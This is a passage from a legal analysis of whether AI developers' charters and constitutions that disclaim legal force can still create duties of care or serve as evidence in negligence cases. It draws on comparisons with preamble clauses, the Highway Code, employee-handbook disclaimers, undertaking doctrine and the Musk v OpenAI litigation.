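Canadian judges went further with a preamble that had no such clause. As McKenna and colleagues recount, the Supreme Court of Canada held in 1981 that the preamble to the country's 1867 constitution "has no enacting force". In 1997 the same court used that preamble to find an implied guarantee of judicial independence, and struck down provincial legislation that interfered with it. Opponents of giving Australia's new preamble a legal role cited the case as a warning. McKenna and colleagues considered it an outlier, and thought an Australian court could not act in the same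 way without damaging its own legitimacy.

### The Highway Code and the Model Rules

The Highway Code takes a different approach, which long predates the 1988 Act. In 1970 a member of Parliament asked the government to list the penalties attached to each section of the Code. According to Hansard (1970), the official record of debates, the minister replied that there were none, but that under a 1960 statute a party to a case could rely on someone's failure to observe the Code.

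Section 38(7) rules out only automatic criminal liability for a breach, although lawyers sometimes summarise it as ruling out all automatic liability. The courts have established an equivalent rule for civil claims. In *Powell v Phillips* (1972), a case about a pedestrian walking in the road at night, the Court of Appeal held that breaking the Code does not create a presumption of negligence and is one circumstance among others. *Personal injuries Motorcycle accidents* (2024), a legal guide for injury claims, adds that a rider who followed the Code may still have been negligent.

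Judges nevertheless take the Code seriously. One judge called it "a good starting point" in a judgment, published by The National Archives, about a driver accused of changing speed to stop another from overtaking.

The Court of Appeal's decision in *Lac & Ors v Clayton* (2009) shows how far that goes. One evening in November 2003, diesel on a London flyover made several cars lose control. Three men got out of a damaged Volkswagen and stood beside it. Within about two minutes, another car came over the brow and slid into the Volkswagen, killing one of the men and injuring the other two. Its driver admitted liability but argued that the men were partly to blame, because the Code advises people to move away from the traffic after a breakdown or accident.

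The trial judge thought the passages cited did not apply directly, since they were mainly about motorways. Lady Justice Smith, with whom the other two judges agreed, held that the Code's words could be adapted to other situations "as a matter of sound common sense". But she also held that the Code did not impose "any higher or different standard" from the one the trial judge was about to apply anyway, which was whether the men had taken reasonable care for their own safety. She accepted that there was probably a safer place further down the slope, but the men had not been negligent, because they were shaken and had had very little time, and it was not obvious where to go.

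The defendant in that case used the Code against the people he had injured. Section 38(7) permits this because it lets "any party" rely on a breach as evidence for or against liability. An AI charter is less likely to be used this way because it mostly contains promises by the developer, which usually only the developer can break.

The American Model Rules use a similar structure. Carr Maloney (2019), a law firm, explains that under paragraph 20, breaking a rule should neither give a client a cause of action nor create a presumption that the lawyer breached a legal duty, but it may be evidence of a breach because the rules "do establish standards of conduct by lawyers". If there were a presumption, a client could prove the violation and the lawyer would then have to rebut the presumption. Without one, the client can use the violation as evidence but still has to persuade the court that a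 careful lawyer would have acted differently.

The sentence allowing evidentiary use was not in the original 1983 version, which warned against treating the rules as adding to lawyers' legal duties. Many courts admitted violations as evidence anyway, but some resisted. In *Hizey v Carpenter* (1992), the Supreme Court of Washington held that expert witnesses in malpractice cases could not mention the ethics rules to the jury. They could still testify that a careful lawyer would have avoided the conflict of interest, even if they based that opinion on the rules. The jury would then hear the substance of a rule without learning its source. Zines had expected much the same of judges barred from using a preamble.

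The American Bar Association added the sentence on evidence in 2002. Judging by those two decades, a drafter who wants courts to use a document as evidence is safer saying so in the document than leaving judges to infer it.

### Why a copy of section 125A would defeat the purpose

Suppose a developer wants a charter on which nobody can sue, but which courts may consult when they decide how a careful developer behaves. The case against borrowing section 125A runs as follows:

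1. A charter can guide a court only if the court may use it, either to interpret the law or as evidence.
2. Section 125A denied the preamble interpretive use as well as legal force.
3. A charter with the same clause would therefore reject one kind of guidance outright, and leave courts to guess whether it also rejected evidentiary use.
4. Section 38(7) limits what follows automatically from a breach of the Highway Code, and expressly allows parties to use the breach as evidence.
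5. A clause modelled on section 38(7) therefore fits the developer's aim better.

The third step of the argument is open to challenge. Section 125A does not mention evidence, so a clause copied from it arguably wouldn't affect evidentiary use. What a careful developer would have done is largely a question of fact. A court that reads a charter to learn which tests were available in March, and what they could detect, is not interpreting any law. Gibbs's suggestion about native title cases rested on the same distinction between finding facts and interpreting law.

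This objection has more merit. Drafters can exclude evidence expressly, as the *Civil Liability Act 2002* of New South Wales does by making an apology inadmissible as evidence of fault. Section 125A contained no such exclusion, and the government's explanatory statement, *Preamble Referendum*, described the section only in terms of legal force and interpretation. A court could reasonably infer that the drafters did not forbid uses they did not list.

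But it could also infer the opposite. In the case for a Yes vote in the Australian Electoral Commission's pamphlet, voters were assured that the preamble would have "no legal effect", and helping someone win a lawsuit is a legal effect in the ordinary sense. A developer's lawyer would argue that a charter with "no legal force" should carry no weight against the developer.

The line between interpreting law and finding facts is also less clear than the objection implies. If the second limb of section 125A covered the common law, as McKenna and colleagues thought, it also covered negligence. A judge who decides for the first time whether AI developers owe a duty to people injured by a customer's machinery is developing the law, and would find it awkward to cite a charter that disclaimed any role in interpretation. The same would be true if a statute required "appropriate" testing without defining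 the word, and a judge wanted to know what developers considered appropriate.

The objection is partly right. Interpretive use matters less for a company's charter than for a constitutional preamble, because courts seldom read statutes in light of a company's own policies. Evidentiary use matters more, and section 125A did not clearly deny it. The conclusion still holds, but for a more modest reason than the one in the numbered argument. Copying section 125A would invite a dispute over whether a developer's charter could be used as evidence, whereas following section 38(7) would settle that question in advance.

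### Who can give instructions to a judge

Whether courts must comply with a non-enforcement clause depends on who wrote it, which the comparison so far has ignored. Section 125A would have been part of the Constitution, which Australian judges have a duty to apply. Section 38(7) is part of an Act of Parliament, and British judges must give effect to it whether or not they think breaches of the Highway Code are relevant. Judges still decide what such clauses mean, as Kenny did in Ireland, but they can't disregard them.

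Even a constitution binds only the courts that operate under it. In the 1999 pamphlet, Andren told voters that opinion was divided on whether international courts could use the preamble to rule on Australia's obligations. Section 125A could not have settled that, because an international court takes its rules from treaties and other international law. Developers face a similar problem on a larger scale, since courts in dozens of countries may consider the same charter.

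Legislatures can also exclude evidence completely. Under a federal statute, 23 U.S.C. § 409, American courts may not admit certain data that public authorities collect to identify dangerous stretches of road. Congress wanted the authorities to look for hazards without creating evidence for people suing them. The US Supreme Court upheld the statute, which also binds state courts, in *Pierce County v Guillen* (2003), a case that arose from a fatal collision in Washington State.

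An AI developer might have the same worry about its own safety tests, but it cannot pass such a rule. Under Rule 402 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, relevant evidence is admissible in federal court unless the Constitution, a federal statute, those rules or other rules made by the Supreme Court provide otherwise. A notice on a company's website is not one of those exceptions. If it were, manufacturers would print the notice on all their test reports, and injured people would be unable to use as evidence the documents most likely to show what the manufacturer knew.

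A company's non-enforcement clause is only a statement by a possible defendant about how it would like others to treat its words. How much it achieves depends on which legal effect the company wants to deny. It can do a lot to prevent a right to sue in contract, because contractual obligations depend on what the parties intended. It can somewhat weaken a claim based on reliance, because a prominent disclaimer may make it unreasonable to depend on a promise. It has little effect on interpretation or evidence, where judges follow rules that the company did not make.

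A business customer that accepts a company's terms of service may agree to limit the claims it brings and sometimes the material it uses to support them, subject to laws on unfair terms. Those limits do not bind the injured warehouse worker, who never agreed to them.

The Model Rules fall between these two positions, because the American Bar Association is a private body and its text binds no one until a state adopts it, usually through the state's highest court. Adoption can also be partial. The Minnesota Supreme Court's *Minnesota Rules of Professional Conduct* (2022) prescribes the rules but includes the explanatory comments only "for convenience", without the court's approval. Similarly, if a court or legislature adopted part of an AI charter, the rest would not automatically gain the same status.

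The Highway Code carries more weight because of how the government writes it. Before making most changes, the Secretary of State must consult representative organisations and lay the proposals before both Houses of Parliament for forty days, during which either House can block them. The Code then applies to everyone on the road. A developer writes its charter for itself and can revise it whenever it likes. Even if the charter copies the wording of section 38(7), it lacks the process that makes judges treat the Code as a fair account of careful driving.

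The best argument for letting judges use a preamble is weaker for an AI developer's charter, because no electorate has endorsed the charter. McKenna and colleagues point out that judges inevitably draw on values when the law is unclear, and argue that it is better for them to use values the people have endorsed than their own impressions of what the community believes. Judges in AI cases will also have to find standards somewhere, and a charter is at least public, so both sides can read and criticise it. But a court that deferred to it would let one of the parties, the developer, help set the standard for its own conduct.

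That concern is strongest when a developer cites its charter in its own defence, and much weaker when an injured person cites the charter against the developer, because the company is then judged by words it chose. Courts also have good reason to treat the two kinds of private clause differently. A developer is free to accept that anyone may use its charter as evidence, because the argument it gives up is its own. If it instead declares that nobody may use the charter in court, it is trying to limit other people's rights, and people with no connection to the company can ignore the clause.

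## Whether a charter that disclaims legal force can still create a duty

A plaintiff does not always need a charter to show that a developer owed a duty of care. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother alleges that her son became dependent on a role-playing chatbot, which harmed him and led to his suicide. Fathom, an AI governance group, explains that the court let her negligence claim proceed because she alleged that the developers knew the product was risky and released it anyway. The same argument would work against a developer that had never published a charter.

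A charter matters as a source of duty mainly where the general law would impose no duty, or would require less than the developer promised. Negligence law often provides no compensation for purely financial loss, and it seldom makes one company responsible for supervising another. A promise can sometimes fill those gaps. Whether a disclaimer prevents this depends on which legal rule would make the promise binding.

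### Honour clauses

English courts presume that business people who make an agreement intend it to bind them legally. An honour clause is a term that rebuts this presumption. The leading example comes from the carbon paper trade. In 1913 the manufacturer JR Crompton and another paper maker signed a document with Rose and Frank, Crompton's American distributor. The parties "honourably" pledged to carry out the arrangement, but stated that it "shall not be subject to legal jurisdiction in the law courts". Crompton later refused some of the distributor's orders, and Rose and Frank sued.

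In *Rose and Frank and Co v JR Crompton and Bros Ltd* (1924), the trial judge thought a clause disclaiming legal force was contrary to public policy and gave it no effect. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lord Justice Atkin saw "nothing necessarily absurd" in business people relying on honour or self-interest instead of law. The House of Lords also upheld the clause, because courts must give effect to a clear and unambiguous term like this, whatever the reason for it. A party that breaks such an arrangement owes no damages, though its reputation may suffer.

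The Lords nevertheless enforced the orders that Crompton had already accepted, since each was a separate contract of sale. Similarly, a developer with an honour clause in its charter would still have to perform its contracts with customers.

Softer wording gives less protection. In *Edwards v Skyways* (1964), an airline promised a redundant pilot an "ex gratia" payment, then refused to pay, arguing that the phrase showed it had not meant to be bound. The English High Court held that the phrase meant only that the airline was not admitting any earlier obligation to pay. A court could read "voluntary" in an AI charter in the same way. President Trump called the September 2026 accord "morally binding", which comes closer to an honour clause because it implies a contrast with legally binding, but his description is not a term of the accord.

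American law reaches a similar result under a different rule. Section 21 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an unofficial summary of case law that American courts often follow, does not require people to intend legal consequences when they make a contract. But under the same section, a party who makes clear that a promise should not affect legal relations may prevent a contract from forming.

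Most charters would fail as contracts even without a disclaimer, because the developer doesn't ask the reader to do anything in return. A promise to the public can bind the person who makes it if they invite people to do something in return. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1893), a company advertised £100 for anyone who caught influenza after using its smoke ball as directed, and the Court of Appeal made it pay a customer who did. A developer makes this type of promise if it offers a reward for finding faults in its model, but not if it only announces that it will look for faults.

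### How clear a disclaimer must be

American employers often issue handbooks that promise staff fair treatment but deny that the promises are binding, so courts have had many chances to decide when such a denial works.

In *Woolley v. Hoffmann-La Roche* (1985), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that an employee could enforce a manual's implied promise to dismiss staff only for good cause, unless the manual contained a clear and prominent disclaimer. The court thought it unfair for an employer to let employees believe a promise and then go back on it. Nine years later, in *Nicosia v. Wakefern Food Corp.*, the same court rejected a disclaimer because nothing in its type or layout would have drawn an employee's attention. The court also regarded the employer's description of the manual's terms as "not contractual" as confusing legalese.

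In *Swanson v. Liquid Air Corporation* (1992), an employer's benefits booklet stated that it was not a contract, but a separate memorandum promised employees at least one warning before dismissal for most kinds of misconduct. The Washington Supreme Court refused to treat the disclaimer as an "eternal escape hatch" from whatever the employer promised elsewhere. The rule is less definite in California, where many AI developers are based. The California Supreme Court held in *Guz v. Bechtel* (2000) that a handbook disclaimer is not always decisive, but that courts should not ignore it.

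An AI developer could easily repeat these employers' mistakes. New Jersey courts would probably reject a disclaimer written in legal jargon at the end of a long charter. A disclaimer in the charter also might not cover a blog post or speech in which an executive makes the same promise more firmly.

The handbook cases are only a partial guide, because courts can treat an employee's continued work as consideration for the employer's promise, while a member of the public who reads a charter gives nothing in return. The cases apply much more directly to the developer's own staff. If a safety framework promised that employees could report violations without retaliation, and the company dismissed an engineer who reported one, the engineer could rely on Woolley and the other handbook cases.

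### Charters and terms of service

A customer already has a contract with the developer, so the dispute is about whether the charter forms part of it. Under California law, a contract can incorporate another document if the reference is clear and brought to the other party's attention, and that party can easily find the text. Terms of service commonly incorporate rules for customers, but not promises by the developer. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for instance, required users to comply with its usage policies and stated that they were the entire agreement about its services. If the logistics firm in the warehouse example had accepted similar terms, it would have trouble showing that the testing promise was part of its contract.

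The customer has a stronger case if the contract terms promise that the developer will follow its charter. If the charter disclaims legal force, the contract then contains both a promise and language that nearly withdraws it. Courts try to read such documents together and may resolve any remaining ambiguity against the company that drafted them.

Online platforms have already faced claims based on their own terms. In *Calise v. Meta Platforms* (2024), Facebook users who had bought goods through fraudulent advertisements relied on a statement in Meta's terms that it would take "appropriate action" against harmful conduct. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the contract claim continue, holding that it was not barred by Section 230, a statute that protects websites from liability as publishers of other people's content. The court did not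 decide whether Meta had broken a binding promise.

An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), is more useful to a developer. A Yahoo employee had assured a woman that the company would deal with fake profiles of her, but they stayed up for about two more months. The court thought she might be able to enforce that assurance through promissory estoppel if she had reasonably relied on it. It added that a general policy of monitoring content would not be enough, and that a company could avoid liability by disclaiming any intention to be bound. Most charters are more like the general policy than the personal assurance.

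### Promises made to someone else

The injured warehouse worker has no contract with the developer, but might argue that the developer made a promise to someone else for the worker's benefit. Employees of Wal-Mart's suppliers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua made this argument in *Doe v. Wal-Mart Stores* (2009). Wal-Mart's supply contracts contained a code of conduct requiring suppliers to obey local law on matters such as pay, hours and forced labour. The code also stated that Wal-Mart would take "affirmative measures", such as inspections, to monitor compliance. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart had inspected inadequately and knew that suppliers were breaking the code.

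The Ninth Circuit rejected the workers' claims against Wal-Mart. It read the supplier code as reserving Wal-Mart's right to inspect factories and cancel orders, without promising the suppliers that it would inspect, so the workers had no promise to enforce. Their negligence claims also failed, because the court found that Wal-Mart did not control the suppliers' daily treatment of workers and had not taken on a duty to protect them.

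The court did not need a non-enforcement clause to reach this result. The words "will undertake affirmative measures" look like a promise on their own, but they appeared in a document that mainly told suppliers what to do. An AI developer's charter mostly describes the developer's own conduct, so a court would find it harder to read the whole document as a list of reserved rights. The worker would still have to show who the developer made the promise to, and that this person could have enforced it.

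Members of the public may also be unable to enforce a pledge made to a government. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), companies had contracted with the federal government to provide jobs for unemployed residents of East Los Angeles but had not provided them. The California Supreme Court held that the residents could not sue for the lost jobs, because the contracts were meant to benefit the wider community and did not show that the companies had agreed to compensate individuals. Even if the September 2026 accord were a contract between the White House and six developers, an ordinary American suing under it would face the same objection.

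### Undertakings and the Restatement rules

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs that includes negligence, can impose a duty on someone who voluntarily takes on a protective task. Lawyers call this an undertaking. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after the light in a Coast Guard lighthouse failed. The US Supreme Court accepted that the Coast Guard had no duty to provide the lighthouse. But once sailors came to depend on the light it operated, the Coast Guard had to take reasonable care to keep the light working, or warn them that it was out.

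The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* sets out the general rule in section 324A. The defendant must have undertaken to provide a service to another person and should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect a third party. If the defendant performs carelessly and the third party suffers physical harm, liability then requires one of three further facts:

1. The defendant's carelessness increased the risk of harm.
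2. The defendant had taken over a duty that the other person owed to the third party.
3. The harm occurred because the other person or the third party relied on the undertaking.

Increased risk is hard to prove because the risk must be greater than it would have been if the defendant had undertaken nothing. If a developer promises a test and skips it, the model is no more dangerous than it would have been without the promise. The extra danger comes from people who change their behaviour because of the promise. If the logistics firm read the charter, decided not to run its own tests and connected the model to the conveyor, the worker could argue that the firm's reliance caused the injury, even if the worker had never heard of the charter.

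A disclaimer affects this argument only if it changes what the firm can reasonably expect. The sentence "this promise is not legally enforceable" tells the firm that it cannot sue if the developer skips the test, but not that the developer might skip it. The firm could still reasonably believe that the test had taken place. A more effective notice would say that the developer may release models without the test and that customers must run their own. This notice would protect the worker as well as the developer if it persuaded the firm to test.

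Adopting a policy does not by itself amount to an undertaking, as the litigation over Syngenta's genetically modified corn illustrates. Syngenta sold the corn in the United States before China had approved it for import. China began rejecting shipments in 2013, and farmers who had never planted Syngenta's seed sued over the resulting fall in prices. They argued, among other things, that Syngenta had taken on a duty to them by adopting an industry policy on responsible product launches. The federal court in Kansas rejected that argument but let the main negligence claim continue on the ordinary ground that the harm was foreseeable. A jury awarded Kansas farmers almost $218 million in 2017, and Syngenta later agreed to a nationwide settlement of about $1.5 billion.

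The decision is persuasive authority against treating every safety framework as an undertaking, because a company that adopts a policy has not necessarily agreed to perform a service for anyone. It is weaker authority on bodily injury, because the farmers had lost money and the Restatement rule covers physical harm. Defeating an undertaking claim also may not help a developer much, since Syngenta won that point and still paid.

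*An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) surveys reported decisions, covering internal company policies as well as formal standards, and reaches a compatible conclusion. Hurwitz and Lu think courts are unlikely to treat early AI standards as "duty-defining baselines" and expect the standards to appear in lawsuits mainly as evidence.

### Published claims of control

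English law gives a company's public statements more weight when they describe how closely it supervises others. In *Vedanta Resources v Lungowe* (2019), 1,826 Zambian villagers sued a copper mine's operator and its London parent company, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had polluted their water. A parent company does not owe a duty merely because it owns a subsidiary, so the villagers relied partly on reports in which Vedanta had described its oversight of environmental standards across the group.

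The UK Supreme Court let the claim proceed. Lord Briggs explained that a parent company may owe a duty if it takes active steps to make its subsidiaries follow a group policy. He added that it may also owe one if its published materials claim that it supervises them in this way, even if it does not. Failing to supervise could then amount to "the abdication of a responsibility which it has publicly undertaken". In *Okpabi v Royal Dutch Shell* (2021), the court allowed Nigerian communities to pursue a similar claim over oil pollution.

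Both rulings decided only that the claims were arguable. Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no trial court decided whether its reports had helped to create a duty. An AI developer's relationship with a business customer is also looser than a parent's with its subsidiary. The reasoning would apply best to a developer that claims continuing control over its models after release, for example by saying that it monitors how customers use them and stops dangerous uses. Such a claim differs from Wal-Mart's code, which the Ninth Circuit read as giving the company an option to inspect.

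A disclaimer can prevent some duties of care. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), a bank gave a favourable report on a client's finances "without responsibility", and an advertising agency that relied on it lost money. The House of Lords held that a careless statement could make its author liable for financial loss, but that the bank's disclaimer prevented any duty from arising.

Parliament has since limited that defence. Under section 2 of the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a business cannot use a contract term or notice to exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. For other losses, the exclusion must be reasonable. In *Smith v Eric S Bush* (1990), the House of Lords applied the Act to a surveyor's notice that denied any duty, so a business cannot escape the Act by rewording an exclusion of liability as a denial of duty. If the warehouse were in England,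 the developer could not rely on its non-enforcement clause to defeat a negligence claim for the worker's lost fingers.

### OpenAI's founding promises

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI is the closest a court has come to deciding whether an AI developer's founding promises bind it. Musk co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He sued in federal court in California in August 2024, alleging that his co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had broken promises to keep it non-profit and open source.

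In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit business while the case continued. Courthouse News reported that she found no contract or gift document setting out terms, only a series of emails. She wrote that it was "debatable" whether Musk's emails and social media posts were enough to form a contract or charitable trust, as quoted by Firstpost.

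Two months later, in *Elon Musk, et al., v. OpenAI, Inc., et al* (2025) in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she dismissed the claim that the emails were an express contract, meaning one stated in words. She allowed a claim that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract. Musk later dropped that claim in favour of one for unjust enrichment. The judge also held that the alleged promises were more than puffery, meaning boasting too vague to sue over.

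OpenAI's public announcement, the document most like a charter, helped Musk less than his private correspondence did. Published on OpenAI's website in December 2015, it said the organisation aimed to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The judge dismissed Musk's false advertising claim because he had not relied on the announcement. By his own account he had agreed to fund the project in June, six months earlier, and he had helped to write the announcement.

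In January 2026 Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported. In her ruling, published by FindLaw as *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*, she considered two ways a promise might have legal consequences without being a contract.

A charitable trust arises when a donor gives property for a specific charitable purpose. OpenAI argued that Musk had made a gift for its general purposes, which would not create a trust. The judge found a real dispute about whether he had attached conditions, and held that a condition could support a trust even if it matched what OpenAI already intended to do. She also held that a donor may sue to enforce such a trust. That reasoning would not help a member of the public who had not donated to OpenAI.

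The other possibility was promissory fraud. Under California law, making a promise implies an intention to keep it, so a promise made without that intention can be a false statement of fact. Altman and Brockman had assured Musk in 2017 that they still supported the non-profit structure. Brockman's private notes from that November include the line "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (A b-corp is a type of for-profit company.) The judge thought a jury could read the notes as evidence of an intention to deceive.

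The jury never reached these questions because it found, on May 18, 2026, that Musk had sued too late. It had heard three weeks of testimony and deliberated for two hours. Its role was advisory, but the judge accepted its finding the same day (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that she dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as untimely, and that the jury had not ruled on the merits. Musk promised to appeal to the Ninth Circuit (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). In late November, a Chinese news report still described the May verdict as a defeat for Musk, and said that a separate case, in which his companies accuse OpenAI of monopolising the chatbot market, goes to trial in March 2027 (凤凰网, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, 2026).

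The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI's promises were binding, and the rulings did not depend on a non-enforcement clause. Such a clause in the emails would have badly damaged the contract claim. It would have been less effective against the fraud claim, which concerned what the founders intended when they gave their assurances. California's Civil Code also forbids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own fraud.

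### Is Claude's constitution a source of legal liability?

The Integrity Institute, a group that studies harms from online platforms, describes Anthropic's constitution for Claude as, in practice, a tool for shaping the model's behaviour. Its paper, *Examining Constitutional AI* by Skeadas, Levine and colleagues, says the constitution neither commits Anthropic to the beliefs it states nor serves as "a source of legal liability". The paper offers no legal argument for this because its subject is accountability. It calls on Anthropic to commit to human rights standards and give users a way to seek redress.

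The constitution probably doesn't create a contractual duty. The public doesn't have to give anything in return for its promises, and most of it describes hopes for how Claude will behave. It also wouldn't become part of a customer's contract unless the terms of service incorporated it. *Doe v. Wal-Mart* and the Syngenta litigation suggest that American courts would be reluctant to find a duty in the document alone.

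However, the claim is too broad. Skeadas and colleagues call the constitution "nothing more than a statement of intent", but a false statement of intent can be the basis for promissory fraud. If Anthropic had promised to preserve its models' weights while secretly planning to delete them, the lack of a contract would not be a complete defence against someone who had reasonably relied on the promise and lost money as a result. There is no evidence that Anthropic did this. Skeadas and colleagues also warn that the constitution's grand language may create misleading expectations, which is a reason to expect liability under consumer-protection law.

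Anthropic could remove much of the remaining uncertainty about contract claims by adding a prominent, plainly worded disclaimer and keeping its other documents consistent with it. The disclaimer would also defeat most claims based on promissory estoppel, and most claims by outsiders seeking to enforce the charter as a promise made for their benefit. It would offer less protection against an undertaking claim if customers still reasonably believed that the company was doing the safety work it described. It would not cancel duties that arise from conduct, such as releasing a dangerous product, taking control of how others use it, or making a promise with no intention of keeping it. The warehouse worker's best claim rests on a duty arising from conduct, because the developer put an untested model on the market when injury was foreseeable. The worker would need the charter only to help prove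 that the developer had been careless.

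## How a charter can count as evidence of reasonable care

If the warehouse worker persuades a court that the developer owed a duty of care, the worker must then show breach, meaning that the developer did less than a reasonable developer would have done before releasing the model. The broken promise does not prove breach on its own, because the law, rather than the charter, sets the standard of care. But jurors who have never worked at an AI company need evidence of what careful developers know and do, and a charter may be the most detailed account they get.

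### Custom and the tugs without radios

Lawyers often start with industry custom, the usual practice of businesses in the same trade. The leading American decision is the Second Circuit's *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928 two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale sank two of the barges off New Jersey. A radio forecast would have warned the tugs' masters to shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater, as several other tows did. The tugs' owner had supplied no radios, and the crews' private sets were not working.

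Hardly any other operator supplied radios either, but Judge Learned Hand did not accept that as an excuse. In the passage reproduced in Whitney's student abridgement, *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand agreed that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but added that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. An adequate radio cost little, was reasonably reliable if the crew maintained it, and obviously protected the barges. It was for the court, not the towing trade, to decide whether a careful owner would have supplied one.

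Under section 13 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* volume on physical and emotional harm, compliance with custom is evidence of reasonable care, and a departure from custom that increases risk is evidence of negligence. Neither is conclusive because, according to a comment quoted in Stewart and Peck's *A Bridge Too Far* (2025), a whole industry may have overlooked new developments or neglected a precaution out of self-interest.

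Custom is most persuasive when it reflects long experience of what goes wrong. AI developers have little of that experience, as Hurwitz and Lu point out, so their shared practices deserve less deference than those of bridge engineers, for example. Charters are also imperfect evidence of custom, because custom is what companies actually do. If five developers promise to run a test and only two do, their charters show that they agree the test is desirable, but they don't show that running it is common practice.

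### Using a charter against its author, for its author and against a rival

The worker's lawyer would use the charter against the company that wrote it. Courts normally exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. American evidence rules exempt a party's own statements when an opponent offers them, so the lawyer could show the jury how the developer had described the danger and the test for it. The developer would then struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen the fault or that no suitable test existed. The lawyer would still have to prove that a careful developer would have run the test on this model.

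A developer that kept its promises might cite the charter in its own defence. The hearsay rule restricts this use more, because a company cannot prove that it tested a model by producing its own announcement that it tests all its models. It would need test records or a witness. With those, the charter helps to show that the company had a safety system and followed it, which is some evidence of care. The charter may also help against punitive damages, the extra sums that American courts can award for especially bad conduct. Hurwitz and Lu cite decisions in which compliance with safety standards counted against such an award. But Hand would not let an industry set its own standard of care, and a single company has an even weaker claim to do so.

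A charter can also be evidence against a company that never signed it. If the warehouse model had come from a rival with no charter, the worker could cite the developers that had promised to run the test. Hand reasoned similarly about radios. Only one towing line supplied them, so there was no custom either way, but he was willing to say that those who thought radios necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

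This last use is the hardest of the three. The charter is hearsay against the rival if the worker offers it to prove that the test works, so the worker would probably need an expert to explain the test and say whether it suited the rival's model. A charter also proves only that some company expected to be able to run a test, whereas a tug with a radio proved that tugs could carry radios. Evidence that the company ran the test, at a known cost, would be much stronger.

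### Most states admit a defendant's own rules, but Virginia does not

Most American courts let a jury consider a defendant's own safety rules without treating them as the standard of care. In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college football player lost part of his leg after hospital staff failed to deal with a cast that was cutting off his circulation. The Illinois Supreme Court allowed the jury to consider the hospital's bylaws alongside state regulations and accreditation standards. It treated all three much like evidence of custom, and as no more conclusive.

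The California Supreme Court similarly held in *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968) that an employer's safety rules are admissible as evidence of what due care requires. The case concerned a collision with a police car on an emergency call. The ruling matters for AI because many of the leading developers are in California.

Missed schedules have damaged public road agencies in court, and a legal digest from the NCHRP, an American highway research programme, collects examples. In one case, Ohio's transport department adopted a policy of fencing bridges from which people might throw objects, but after nearly five years it had fenced only a small minority of the bridges that qualified. Someone then dropped or threw a six-pound piece of concrete from an unfenced bridge and killed a driver. The department said it had needed more time, but the court found that it had arranged no funding for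 more than two years, and the driver's estate won.

In Kansas, an official manual called for immediate repair of badly damaged highway fences. One fence had been down for over a year when a cow got through and a car hit the animal, killing one passenger and injuring another. A jury assigned 35% of the fault to the state's transport department, and the Kansas Supreme Court upheld the verdict. Neither agency had promised anything to the people in the cars. Their documents counted against them because they had recognised a danger, chosen a remedy and then failed to carry it out, as the developer did in the warehouse case.

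Florida courts are more cautious. In *Steinberg v. Lomenick* (1988), an appeals court accepted that a defendant's rules for its employees are relevant evidence of the standard of care, but it found no authority entitling a plaintiff to a jury instruction that breaking such a rule is evidence of negligence. JD Supra's *Policies Alone Fall Short* lists several later Florida decisions holding that internal policies do not establish the standard.

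The retailer Discount Tire benefited from that approach. It had a policy of not servicing tyres more than ten years old, but rotated a customer's 14-year-old tyres anyway. According to a Bloomberg Law article by defence lawyers, the plaintiff's own expert called the policy "above and beyond" what other retailers did. The appeals court held that the industry's standard applied, not the company's stricter one.

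New York excludes internal rules that require more than reasonable care. In *Branham v. Loews Orpheum Cinemas* (2006), a woman tripped over a child sitting in a cinema aisle and relied on the cinema's policy of checking the aisles every 15 to 20 minutes. According to JD Supra, an appeals court held that the policy required more than the law did, so breaking it could not support her claim. The problem is that a judge must decide what reasonable care requires before the jury sees evidence that might help answer that question. This is manageable for cinema aisles but difficult for AI models, with which judges have little experience.

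Virginia excludes private rules from evidence. In *Pullen v. Nickens* (1983), a highway department truck had stopped on a blind curve during roadworks. A pickup going too fast to stop swerved across the centre line and hit an oncoming car. The injured driver showed the jury the department's guidelines on protecting work areas. The Supreme Court of Virginia ordered a new trial for the truck's driver because private rules are inadmissible "either for or against a litigant who is not a party to such rules". It acknowledged that most states disagreed.

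Virginia's rule excluding private rules from evidence comes from *Virginia Railway & Power Co. v. Godsey*, a 1915 decision about a streetcar company. The court reasoned that nobody can "fix the standard of his duty to others" by adopting private rules, which may require more or less than the law. That is true, but it does not justify excluding them, since a private rule can help a jury apply the legal standard without setting it. The better argument for Virginia's position is that jurors may mistake the private rule for the legal standard.

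The *Godsey* court also stressed that the company had written its rules only for its employees, and that the injured passenger did not know about them. Anyone can read a published charter, so a customer who had done so might persuade a Virginia court to treat it differently. The warehouse worker, who had not read the charter, would find that harder. The same rule would prevent a developer in Virginia from using its own charter to show that it had been careful.

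### Hurwitz and Lu's survey of 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw and selected 107 relevant cases to learn how courts treat industry standards in practice. They report that compliance was almost never conclusive and noncompliance was rarely enough by itself. They were most surprised by how often the parties argued about evidence. Many disputes were over whether an expert could rely on a standard, or whether jurors would mistake it for the law.

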